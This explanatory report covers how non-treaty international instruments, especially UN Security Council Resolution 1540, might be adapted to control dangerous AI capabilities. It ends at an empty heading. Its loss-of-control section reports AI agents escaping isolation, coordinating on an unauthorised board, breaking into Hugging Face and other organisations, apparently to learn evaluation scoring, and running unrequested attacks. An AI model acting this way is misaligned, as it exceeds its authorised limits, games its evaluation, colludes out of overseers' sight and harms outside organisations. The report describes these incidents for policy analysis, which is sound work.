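# Non-treaty international instruments for governing dangerous AI capabilities

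## What are non-treaty instruments, and what would they control?

Non-treaty international instruments are rules, arrangements and commitments that states adopt without signing and ratifying a new treaty. Governments have used them for decades to limit access to nuclear, chemical and biological technology and to other dual-use goods, which have civilian uses as well as military or other harmful ones. More recently, governments have begun applying them to artificial intelligence, because some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can help users attack computer networks and might help with parts of weapons work. Whether these instruments suit AI depends partly on how they work and partly on what governments would have to restrict access to.

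### Treaties and the alternatives

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, so a state that breaks it is legally responsible for the breach. States usually bind themselves to a treaty by ratifying it, which often requires a legislature's approval. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a non-binding agreement, by contrast, as one that does not trigger international law's rules on compliance and state responsibility.

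The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell non-binding agreements from treaties, and the chair of its drafting committee set out the first results in June 2026. According to *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), the test is whether the participants intended to be legally bound, not what the document is called, so a "memorandum of understanding" can turn out to be a treaty. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that the participants did not intend this, but other provisions can contradict it. These conclusions are provisional, and the committee has not yet worked out the list of indicators for cases where the text does not address legal force.

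Five forms matter for controlling dangerous technology.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter VII resolution | The UN Security Council | All UN member states, legally | Member states through national law; the Council can add sanctions | Resolution 1540 (2004), on weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors |
| Supplier group | Exporting states, usually by consensus | Members, politically; exporters, legally, once members put the control lists into national law | National licensing and customs authorities | Wassenaar Arrangement, on arms and dual-use technology |
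| Interdiction coalition | States that endorse shared principles for stopping suspect shipments | Participants, politically | Participants' navies, police and customs, within existing law | Proliferation Security Initiative |
| Peer-review body | Governments that set standards and assess one another | Members, politically | National regulators, under pressure from published assessments | Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering and terrorist financing |
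| Political commitment | States, companies or both | Those who make it, politically | Nobody but the participants and their critics | Bletchley Declaration (2023), on AI risk |

A non-treaty instrument can still be binding, as the first row shows. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, every member agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions, whether or not it sits on the Council. Under Chapter VII, the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, then decides on measures, which can range from cutting economic relations to military action. The Charter is itself a treaty, but the Council can act under it without states negotiating and ratifying a new one.

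Supplier groups' guidelines gain legal force differently, through their members' domestic law. The guidelines create no obligation between states, but a member that copies the agreed list into its export law can prosecute a company that ships a listed item without a licence. Fife notes more generally that an agreement that is not binding under international law can still have binding effects under a participant's internal law.

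National governments must carry out even Security Council decisions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that each member state must implement UN sanctions at home and report on its own compliance. Supplier groups also decide by consensus, so one unwilling member can stop the rest. The paper cites accusations that Russia has undermined the Wassenaar Arrangement by blocking updates to its control lists.

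Treaties do not always solve these problems. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty with no formal process for inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. The Obama administration concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without the Senate's treaty process, yet Iran accepted extensive monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could report whether Iran was keeping its side. Verification (gathering and judging evidence independently of a party's own word) therefore does not depend on whether an agreement is a treaty. However, the Iran deal lacked any way to keep a major party in. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later reduced its compliance.

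### Why states choose them, and what they give up

The simplest reason to use a non-treaty instrument is that treaties are hard to ratify. A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Bradley and colleagues count about 23 treaties a year sent to the Senate under Clinton, about 12 under George W. Bush and about five under Obama. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Bradley and colleagues also assembled databases of more than three thousand non-binding US agreements, many of which no central office had collected. Their survey of other countries found that many had also shifted toward non-binding agreements.

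Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments choose informal agreements to reach a bargain quickly and quietly, and to keep the option of changing or abandoning it. The option to revise is useful for technology controls because lists of controlled equipment soon go out of date. Governments can also start with the few states that matter most. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, observes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the top AI models. A supplier group containing only the United States and China could therefore cover most of the field, although these two states have the strongest reasons to distrust each other.

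The disadvantages of non-treaty instruments are harder to measure. Lipson holds that a treaty makes a promise more credible because the state publicly stakes its reputation on it, while an informal promise is less visible and more equivocal. In his notes, he gives the example of SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union that the United States never ratified. The Reagan administration said that it "would not undercut" the agreement if Moscow reciprocated, but left unclear which parts it would observe. Within a few years, Washington was accusing the Soviets of violating "political commitments", and Moscow was rejecting the charges and making its own. Neither side had a settled text of obligations to argue from.

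Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, adds that negotiators have reason to prefer a binding text if they want to use domestic courts or want a breach to do more damage to a state's reputation. The difference is one of degree, because international law itself relies heavily on reciprocity and reputation, and Bradley and colleagues conclude that non-binding agreements often work much as binding ones do. At the domestic level, they stress that a government that bypasses its legislature can also keep the agreement from the public. That matters for AI controls, because outsiders would need to see the terms to judge whether anyone is keeping them.

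The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) goes through formal signature and ratification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than with who may obtain a model that can help attack a power grid.

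### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could greatly help someone cause mass harm, such as by attacking critical networks or making biological weapons. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, measures this help against what the actor could already do, and he adds that poor laboratory oversight or weak policing can matter as much as the model. A capability that adds little to what a state weapons laboratory can do might add a great deal to what a small group can do, which is the reason for concern about non-state actors (people or groups not acting under a state's lawful authority).

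The evidence is stronger for cyberattack than for biology. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. It tested whether the model could carry out a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victim later installs from a trusted source. The model succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's report, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The attacks were simulated, and because the safeguards were off, the results reflect what a thief or an insider might get from the model, which is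 more than an ordinary customer would get.

Developers are more hesitant about biology. Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The one randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work, which appeared in 2026, found no clear benefit from AI help. It used models from mid-2025, so it does not establish how much current systems could help a beginner. It does suggest that a model's knowledge of written biology is not proof that a novice using it can do the laboratory work.

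This uncertainty affects any rule that applies once a model becomes "dangerous". Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who has pointed out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is not the same as helping someone build a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Such trials are slow, and a new model may be on sale before the results are in. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to give positive evidence of safety, though they accept that nobody can yet provide a full proof. The UK institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

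Governments therefore have to choose between acting on suggestive evidence and waiting for better evidence that may arrive after the capability has spread. Export controls have always involved some action on suggestive evidence, but with AI, the people who write the control lists cannot identify the capability by a part number.

### Where access can be controlled

Using a frontier model requires computing hardware and either a copy of the model or a connection to someone else's. Building one requires far more hardware and the knowledge of how to train it. Each of these could be controlled, but instruments designed for centrifuges and chemical precursors suit some of them much better than others.

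**Chips** are the closest match to the goods that states already control. They are physical objects that buyers cannot copy, and governments can trace them, at least in principle, because their supply chain is concentrated. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. Training computation tends to rise with capability, so lawmakers use it as a first filter. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Proposals for international agreements start regulating anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range that suggests little agreement on where danger begins. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models over time.

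**Model weights** are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Because they are stored as a computer file, a thief can copy them perfectly, and once copies circulate, there is little chance of tracing them all. The holder can also defeat most safeguards by removing safety filters and training the model further. Control is therefore possible mainly before the weights leave the developer's computers, through security against theft and decisions about release. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has already given up that control. The faster such models catch up with the frontier, the less restrictions on other models can delay the spread of their capabilities.

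**Remote access** is the use of a model over the internet while its weights stay with the provider. The user receives answers but no copy of the model. The provider can check identities, log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. This makes use traceable to an account, but not always to the person behind it, because accounts can be resold or opened under false names. Nothing physical crosses a border here either, and whether export law covers such use became a practical question in June 2026, when the United States placed export controls on two Anthropic models.

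**Know-how** is the hardest to control. Training methods are recorded in documents and code, but staff also know them and can pass them on by changing jobs, which may leave little record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of these "algorithmic secrets" alongside chips and weights as a way to restrict AI development. But if rival teams can find the same methods themselves, secrecy will at best delay them.

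Michael O'Hanlon, another respondent to Chan, argues that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier. That seems right for weights and know-how, but it is less true of frontier training, which still needs many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher point out. The footprint is largest during training and shrinks sharply once someone has a finished copy of the model.

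### Misuse and loss of control

The danger discussed so far is that someone obtains a capability and misuses it. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an eventual international halt to frontier development, distinguish this from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' interests. Their worst case is human extinction, a forecast many others dispute. There are already documented cases of AI systems taking unauthorised actions on a smaller scale.

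In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The UK institute's result for Astra belongs partly under this heading too, since nobody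 had requested the simulated attacks and their targets lay outside the task.

In each of these cases, the developer lawfully held the model and was testing it. Non-proliferation tools restrict transfers based on who the recipient is and what the recipient intends, and these incidents had no recipient, so there was no transfer to license. Better containment during tests, outside monitoring, or a duty to report incidents promptly might have helped, but those are rules for how developers conduct their own work.

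Barnett and Scher make the same distinction when they compare possible futures. In one, the US government concentrates advanced AI in a national project and keeps it from everyone else. They rate the risk of misuse as low and the risk of loss of control as high. These ratings are the judgement of two committed advocates, but the logic does not depend on their pessimism, because keeping outsiders from a model does not control what the model itself does.

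The two dangers partly overlap. When fewer parties hold a hazardous model, there are fewer places where it can escape control, and a government that could monitor large training runs could use that ability against either danger. But a state could enforce every export rule perfectly and still have an incident like the Hugging Face one, because a list of trusted partners allowed to use a restricted model would include companies like OpenAI.

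## How did the Security Council bind every state on weapons of mass destruction?

On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the votes of its 15 members bound all 191 states then in the UN. Many of those states doubted the Council's right to do this, and more than twenty years later, states have still not passed many of the required laws.

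### From terrorist finance to weapons

The Council had set a precedent with Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution requires all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and report on their progress to a Counter-Terrorism Committee. These duties are general, whereas the Council had until then mainly used Chapter VII against a fairly specific threat in a specific situation, according to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis by Christer Ahlström published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2007.

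The rules on weapons of mass destruction had a similar gap, because diplomats had written the main treaties to stop weapons from spreading among states. The Chemical Weapons Convention did oblige its parties to pass criminal laws covering private individuals, and the Biological Weapons Convention had a less detailed provision, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had no equivalent. The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995, but governments did not put proliferation by non-state actors on the international agenda until after September 2001. Amending the biological and nuclear treaties would have meant long and politically difficult negotiations. Supplier groups could change their guidelines quickly, but only for their own members. The Security Council could adopt a Chapter VII resolution quickly and make it binding on every state.

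President George W. Bush proposed a Security Council resolution to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He wanted the Council to call on all members to criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within their borders. In February 2004, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a sales network that supported other states' nuclear programmes, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that year that the network had sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. Governments had worried about terrorists buying weapons technology, and the Khan case strengthened the argument for action by showing that private networks could also sell it to states.

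The United States first negotiated the text with the Council's other four permanent members (Britain, China, France and Russia). Pakistan, then an elected member, later complained of "a long process of restricted consultations" among the five, according to the UN Security Council's record of 28 April. The elected members saw a draft only a few weeks before the vote. Six countries, including Canada, South Africa and Sweden, asked for an open debate, which took place on 22 April. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the German president of the Council limited each speaker to four minutes. By Ahlström's account, most delegations supported the draft's aim, but most also had reservations about making rules for all states in this way.

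The sponsors made some concessions. According to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the official record of the debate, China had already secured the deletion of a reference to interdiction. States that wanted the nuclear powers to disarm got a mention of disarmament obligations in the preamble, where it created no new duty. Others wanted a time limit on the committee overseeing the resolution, and the final text gave it two years. Six days after the debate, all 15 members voted in favour, including Pakistan, whose ambassador had admitted during the debate that his country had recently dismantled a proliferation network involving its own nationals.

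### What every state must do

The first three operative paragraphs of UN *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) set out the core duties. Paragraph 1 requires states only to refrain from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. A country whose criminal code punishes only completed attacks therefore does not comply, because it must also be able to prosecute, for example, someone who pays for a failed attempt to make a nerve agent.

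Paragraph 3 is about legitimate activity. Laboratories, reactors and chemical plants hold materials that could contribute to a weapon, and traders move those materials across borders. States must therefore establish four kinds of domestic control:

- accounting for and securing sensitive items while people produce, use, store or transport them;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing to detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
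- controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment (moving goods through a port on the way to somewhere else) and re-export, with checks on end users and penalties for violations.

The export controls in paragraph 3 must extend to services such as financing and transport. The paragraph refers to proliferation in general, so read literally, it requires controls on sales to a foreign government's weapons programme as well as to a terrorist group. The usual summary of the resolution is narrower. For example, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the domestic measures as aimed at proliferation to non-state actors.

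The rest of the resolution is weaker than its three core duties. The Council imposed those duties with the word "decides", which makes a provision binding, but it only "calls upon" states to submit a first report within six months. It also recognises that national control lists, which exporters and customs officers use to check which goods need a licence, are useful, and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". A state must therefore have effective export controls, but the Council only urges it to list the goods they cover.

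The resolution's definitions are also open to dispute. In a footnote, the UN Security Council defined non-state actors as those acting without a state's lawful authority, whatever their motive, so the term covers smugglers seeking money as well as terrorists. It defined means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver the weapons and are "specially designed" to do so. Ahlström points out that this phrase excludes most existing systems other than nuclear delivery vehicles, so an ordinary drone adapted to spray a pathogen might not count.

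The domestic controls apply to "related materials", which are materials, equipment and technology that "relevant" multilateral treaties and arrangements cover, or that appear on national control lists. The Council did not say which treaties and arrangements it meant, or whose national lists. The supplier groups are the obvious candidates for "arrangements", but a country outside those groups could not tell from the text whether it had to control everything on lists it had no part in writing. Ahlström concludes that the definitions may raise more questions than they answer.

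The laws themselves must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council set no minimum sentence or required number of inspectors. France's ambassador defended this in the April debate, saying that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its penalties and practical measures. This flexibility makes sense because a country with nuclear reactors and a large chemical industry needs different rules from a small island with a busy port. But it also makes it hard to show that a state is in breach. The Stimson Center's study finds that countries disagree about what is appropriate, although model laws and shared examples have brought their views closer. In 2011, the Council asked the committee overseeing the resolution to consider preparing a technical reference guide, but the committee never produced one.

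### The dispute over the Council as lawmaker

In the April 2004 debate, most delegations agreed that terrorists should not have these weapons, but they objected to the Council's 15 members writing rules for everyone else. According to the UN's summary of the debate, *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, India's delegate protested that the Council was taking on ever wider legislative powers and upsetting its balance with the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. The Council would both define the rules and monitor compliance, and India asked who would "monitor the monitors". South Africa called it unjust and unsustainable for the Council to make each state change its national laws. Brazil wanted wording that respected the independence of national legislatures.

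Some of the objections were about who would carry the burden. The Philippine ambassador said that his country produced no such weapons and had "nothing to proliferate", yet would have the same obligations as countries that produced them. The five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and could veto any future change. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that this made the Council the wrong body to oversee either non-proliferation or disarmament. He also denied that the threat was imminent.

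The sponsors answered mainly that the matter was urgent. The United States said that the resolution was the fastest way to deal with a "clear and present" threat, and Britain argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Spain's ambassador accepted that the Council was legislating for the whole international community and concluded that it should act by consensus. Sponsors also tried to reassure states that feared the resolution would become a pretext for military action. Britain said that the draft did not authorise enforcement against anyone and that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

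Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the lack of binding rules and the seriousness of the threat justified an exception. He wanted governments to negotiate a treaty on the subject at the same time. Algeria and Brazil also argued that the resolution did not need to invoke Chapter VII, because Article 25 already made the Council's decisions binding. If the sponsors insisted on invoking it, the two countries wanted it to apply only to the first three paragraphs. The sponsors kept the general reference to Chapter VII. France said that the reference gave the Council's action a legal foundation and, politically, showed how serious the situation was.

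Article 25 of the Charter requires states to obey the Council's decisions, but only "in accordance with the present Charter". Some lawyers read this qualification to mean that a decision that exceeds the Council's powers does not bind anyone. Others reject that reading because it would let each state judge for itself which decisions to obey.

The Charter does not define the "threat to the peace" that the Council must find under Article 39, and lawyers generally accept that the Council has wide discretion. The Council had called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat before, including in 1992 and after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. In 2004, however, it did so without responding to a particular country or crisis. Ahlström cites Matthew Happold, who argued in a 2003 discussion of Resolution 1373 that the Council may use Chapter VII only in a specific situation.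 Ahlström replies that this limit reflects the Council's past practice and does not appear in Article 39.

Article 41's list of measures short of force does not include ordering states to pass laws, but the list is not exhaustive. Ahlström notes that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted the Council's use of Chapter VII to create general obligations. That precedent helps the defenders, but the Council had created the tribunal, and the judges were ruling on a challenge to the tribunal's own legality.

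Another objection is that the Charter lets the Council and the General Assembly only make recommendations about the general level of states' arms. The International Court of Justice also held in 1986 that states are bound only by the arms limits they have accepted. This objection would be serious for a resolution that ordered states to disarm, but it is weaker against Resolution 1540, which concerns private actors and domestic controls and expressly preserves states' rights and obligations under the existing weapons treaties.

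Ahlström finds nothing in the Charter that puts the resolution clearly beyond the Council's powers, and his reading of Articles 39 and 41 is persuasive. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Unanimity is hard to reach in the Council, but agreement among its 15 members is not consent from the other 176 states. Algeria's exception has also become a lasting arrangement, since the Council has repeatedly renewed the resolution's machinery. Ahlström suggests judging acceptance by whether states implement the resolution, because on one legal view even a decision that exceeded the Council's powers can gain acceptance if members comply with it.

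### The 1540 Committee and its matrix

The Council assigned a committee of its 15 members to track implementation. States send the 1540 Committee reports on their laws and controls, and the information goes into a matrix, a standard table for each country with a field for each kind of measure. The matrix turned a dense legal text into something like a checklist, which helped governments see what the Council expected. According to the Stimson Center's study, preparing a report also makes ministries of trade, finance, health and foreign affairs talk to one another, since each is responsible for part of the subject.

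A small group of experts does much of the technical work. The Council formalized the group in 2011, at first with eight members appointed by the UN Secretary-General in consultation with the Committee. The experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government that has not invited them, and they may not tell a state directly how best to implement the resolution. Committee members have argued over whether the experts should only help states or also monitor and evaluate them.

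The Committee formally gives every part of the resolution equal weight and has no systematic method for assessing risk, so a country with a poorly guarded chemical store and weak financial laws gets no official advice on which to fix first. According to the Stimson Center, governments tend to prioritize what they already care about and what they can most easily get help with.

States undergo peer review only if they request it. In August 2017, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan met in Dushanbe to review their implementation together. Such reviews are less common under Resolution 1540 than under narrower agreements, such as those on nuclear security. None of this amounts to verification, because the Committee relies largely on government reports and sends no inspectors to check them. The nuclear and chemical treaties do have inspecting bodies, and the Council instructed that the resolution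 should not alter their responsibilities.

The other main function is assistance. Many states lack the lawyers, customs laboratories or money to do what the resolution requires, so the Council invited better-equipped states to help those that made specific requests. The Committee tries to match requests with offers, and UNODA runs training courses and a trust fund that depends on voluntary contributions. Outside organisations have provided some of the missing help. The Stimson Center, for instance, recruited lawyers and students to draft model legislation free of charge, mainly for Caribbean countries.

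The Council has extended the Committee's mandate several times, most recently on 30 November 2022, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 2663. The resolution keeps the Committee in place until 30 November 2032, retains its group of experts, and requires a comprehensive review of implementation before December 2027 (United Nations, 2022). The unanimous vote was a sign of real support, since it came only nine months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the members were agreeing to continue an existing system, which is much easier than agreeing to a stronger one.

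### Laws on paper and laws applied

The best overall figure comes from the Committee's 2022 comprehensive review, which put global implementation at 56 per cent, up "about 6 per cent" since 2016, according to a 2024 Stimson Center commentary. If that increase means six percentage points, the matrix would not be complete until the 2060s at the same pace.

The 56 per cent figure is the share of fields filled in across all countries' matrices, not the share of states that comply. It counts every field equally, whether the field concerns a major exporter's licensing law or a minor rule in a country that makes and ships almost nothing sensitive. A blank field might mean that a state has no law, or that it has never reported the law it has. As the commentary points out, the figure also does not measure how comprehensive or effective the reported measures are.

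A country that passes an export control act to fill in its matrix gets the same entry whether it has fifty licensing officers or none, and whether or not its customs service has ever opened a suspicious container. Telling these cases apart would require evidence about refused licences, seizures and prosecutions. The 56 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about legislation than about security, though the legislation is still useful because police and prosecutors cannot act against a trafficker whose conduct is legal.

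Many governments seem to pay the resolution only modest attention. The Stimson Center's study counted 47 states that had submitted voluntary national implementation plans. In 2020, 123 states had an official point of contact for the Committee. When researchers surveyed 105 of these contacts, only 34 replied, and many had trouble with reporting or were unsure of their role. States with small bureaucracies have a reasonable excuse, because they face overlapping demands from treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups, and a law against nuclear trafficking may seem less pressing than their other problems. One promising approach, according to the study, is to offer help that also serves a country's own development.

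The assistance system has not solved this problem. States that need technical help struggle to get through the Committee's matching process, despite repeated attempts to streamline it. When the Committee's chair briefed the Council in March 2024, several members acknowledged these difficulties and said efforts to revise the process had stalled. The chair said full implementation "remains a long-term task".

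The rules also have gaps. The 2024 commentary describes a 2021 analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, of how North Korea keeps expanding its nuclear and missile programmes. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals help arrange the trade and finance behind purchases of dual-use goods, often where no relevant regulation applies to them. Banks and exporters may face strict controls while the person who sets up the shell company does not. Paragraph 2 covers assisting and financing, so governments could close much of this gap under the existing text, but the Council has not specifically told them to regulate these professions.

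Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Committee's 2022 consultations that emerging technologies "lower the barrier" for non-state actors seeking the materials and manufacturing techniques for these weapons, according to Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022). Some of what these actors need is information, which can cross borders without passing through customs. The resolution's definition of related materials already includes technology, but many governments have little experience controlling it in this form. At a 2023 meeting on the problem, held by Germany and UNODA in Nuremberg, regulators and academics wanted user-friendly guidance on intangible transfers and better ways to classify sensitive knowledge.

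## Could the Security Council do the same for AI?

Chapter VII gives the Security Council wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace, so the Council could adopt a resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540. Parts of Resolution 1540 already apply to AI-assisted work on chemical and biological weapons, but not to most cyberattacks, where the evidence of dangerous AI capability is strongest.

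### What Resolution 1540 already covers

If an extremist group used a frontier model to help make a nerve agent, the resolution would cover the group's conduct, because it requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing or making chemical weapons, whatever tools they use. It is less clear whether the resolution also covers whoever supplied the model.

The ban on "any form of support" in paragraph 1 is broad enough to include software, advice or an account on a government computer, so a government that knowingly gave the group a model for this purpose would be in breach. But a government that merely fails to regulate an AI company is not obviously supporting customers who misuse its models. Paragraph 2 fills part of this gap by requiring states to outlaw private assistance. Under such a law, prosecutors could charge an engineer who deliberately helped the group get round a model's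 safeguards. The resolution does not specify how much the helper must know, though. Criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent, so a company whose model answered an anonymous customer's questions would probably not be guilty.

The duties to secure sensitive items and control their export apply to "related materials", which include technology, so model weights could in principle qualify if a control list covered them. However, existing lists generally describe technology by the listed item it helps someone make or use, and a general-purpose model does not correspond to any one item. A government could add a particular model's weights to its own list. Other states would then face the question of whose national lists count, which Ahlström raised about the definition of "related materials".

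The case for treating a model as a "means of delivery" is weak, because the term covers only unmanned systems specially designed to deliver the weapons. An AI agent is unmanned in a sense, but it does not physically carry a pathogen. Guidance software for a drone built to spray a chemical agent would more plausibly be covered, as technology related to a delivery system.

The Council could clear up much of this at the comprehensive review due before December 2027 by declaring that "related materials" include AI systems that give major help with these weapons. Members would still have to agree on which systems those are.

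Even that declaration would leave out cyber capability, because malicious code is not a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Someone who hacked a chemical plant to release toxic gas might arguably be covered, but someone who shut down a power grid would not. Resolution 1373 could help if the attackers were terrorists, since it also forbids states to support people involved in terrorist acts. A criminal gang extorting money from hospitals would usually fall outside both resolutions.

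### An illustrative AI resolution

The six clauses below adapt the approach of Resolution 1540 to AI. They are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. Each raises a difficulty that the resolution's drafters in 2004 either did not face or could leave vague.

> Clause 1. The Council determines that access by unauthorised non-state actors to AI systems with dangerous capabilities is a threat to international peace and security, and acts under Chapter VII.

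National legislatures would need a definition of "dangerous capabilities" that they could copy into law. Neither a threshold for training computation nor the existing capability tests would give them a reliable one. The Council could instead ask a committee to keep a list of named models. Its committees normally decide by consensus, though, so the United States and China could each keep their own country's models off the list.

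Resolution 1540 could ban private possession outright because no company has a lawful reason to own a nuclear weapon. But private companies build and own most frontier AI models, so an AI resolution would have to define "unauthorised" possession, and some authority would have to decide which companies may hold the models.

> Clause 2. All states shall refrain from helping non-state actors use such systems for weapons of mass destruction or destructive cyberattacks, and shall make it a crime to give this help knowingly.

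This clause is difficult because lawful security researchers, who test networks for weaknesses with the owners' permission, use many of the same methods as intruders. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Council in September 2026 that his company had relied on a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. According to The Indian Express, he said the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A broad ban on assistance could therefore leave victims worse defended. An exception for authorised security work would avoid this, but providers would have to check whether customers had the network owner's permission. The word "knowingly" protects providers whose customers deceive them, but also those that deliberately avoid finding out.

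> Clause 3. All states shall require developers to protect the weights of such systems against theft and unauthorised release.

Developers of open-weight models publish their weights on purpose. The Council would have to either ban publishing weights above some level of capability or exempt it, and an exemption would let anyone download models as capable as those other developers had to guard. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued to the Council in December 2024 that regulation should not hinder open-source models. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, he also said there was no evidence that current AI posed significantly greater threats than search engines and textbooks. The AI-driven break-ins of 2026 have made that comparison out of date, at least for cyberattacks. His other argument, that open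 models let people all over the world help build the technology, still matters to countries with no frontier developer of their own.

A resolution that copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which excludes official bodies, could require a company to guard its model weights but not cover a defence ministry's laboratory. Thieves could steal the ministry's weights too, but few governments would let a UN committee examine how they store military software. Military AI is already a source of hostility in the Council. In November 2026, Iran's ambassador told the Council that the United States had used Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven system to identify targets in the war of February 2026, according to Young Journalists Club's *نماینده ایران در سازمان ملل هشدار داد* (2026), an Iranian report of his speech.

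> Clause 4. All states shall require companies that offer remote access to such systems to verify their users' identities and refuse requests for prohibited help.

The provider, its data centre and the user may be in three different countries, so the clause would need a rule about which government is responsible. The obvious choice is the provider's home government, because it can inspect and fine the company, but that would put most of the work on very few states. The identity checks would also create records of what named people had asked an AI system, which some governments would want for other purposes. The clause would need to limit how governments could use those records, and states that censor their citizens would probably resist such limits.

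> Clause 5. All states shall report on their laws to a committee within six months and promptly report serious incidents involving such systems.

A government cannot report an incident it has not heard about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would therefore first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A Council resolution would need such rules in every state with a relevant company, and all those states would have to agree on a threshold. States would also hesitate to report a weakness that other states could exploit before it was fixed.

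> Clause 6. A committee of the Council, supported by experts, shall review the reports and arrange help for states that ask for it.

A committee with the powers of the 1540 Committee could record that a country had passed a law on weight security, but not whether the weights were secure. To establish that, its experts would need to test models and inspect developers' defences, which goes far beyond what the 1540 experts may do. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for shared methods of evaluating and verifying AI risks, with credible independent oversight, Yeni Şafak reported. This clause would need both the methods and the oversight, which the permanent members would find the hardest parts to accept.

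### The Council's meetings on AI

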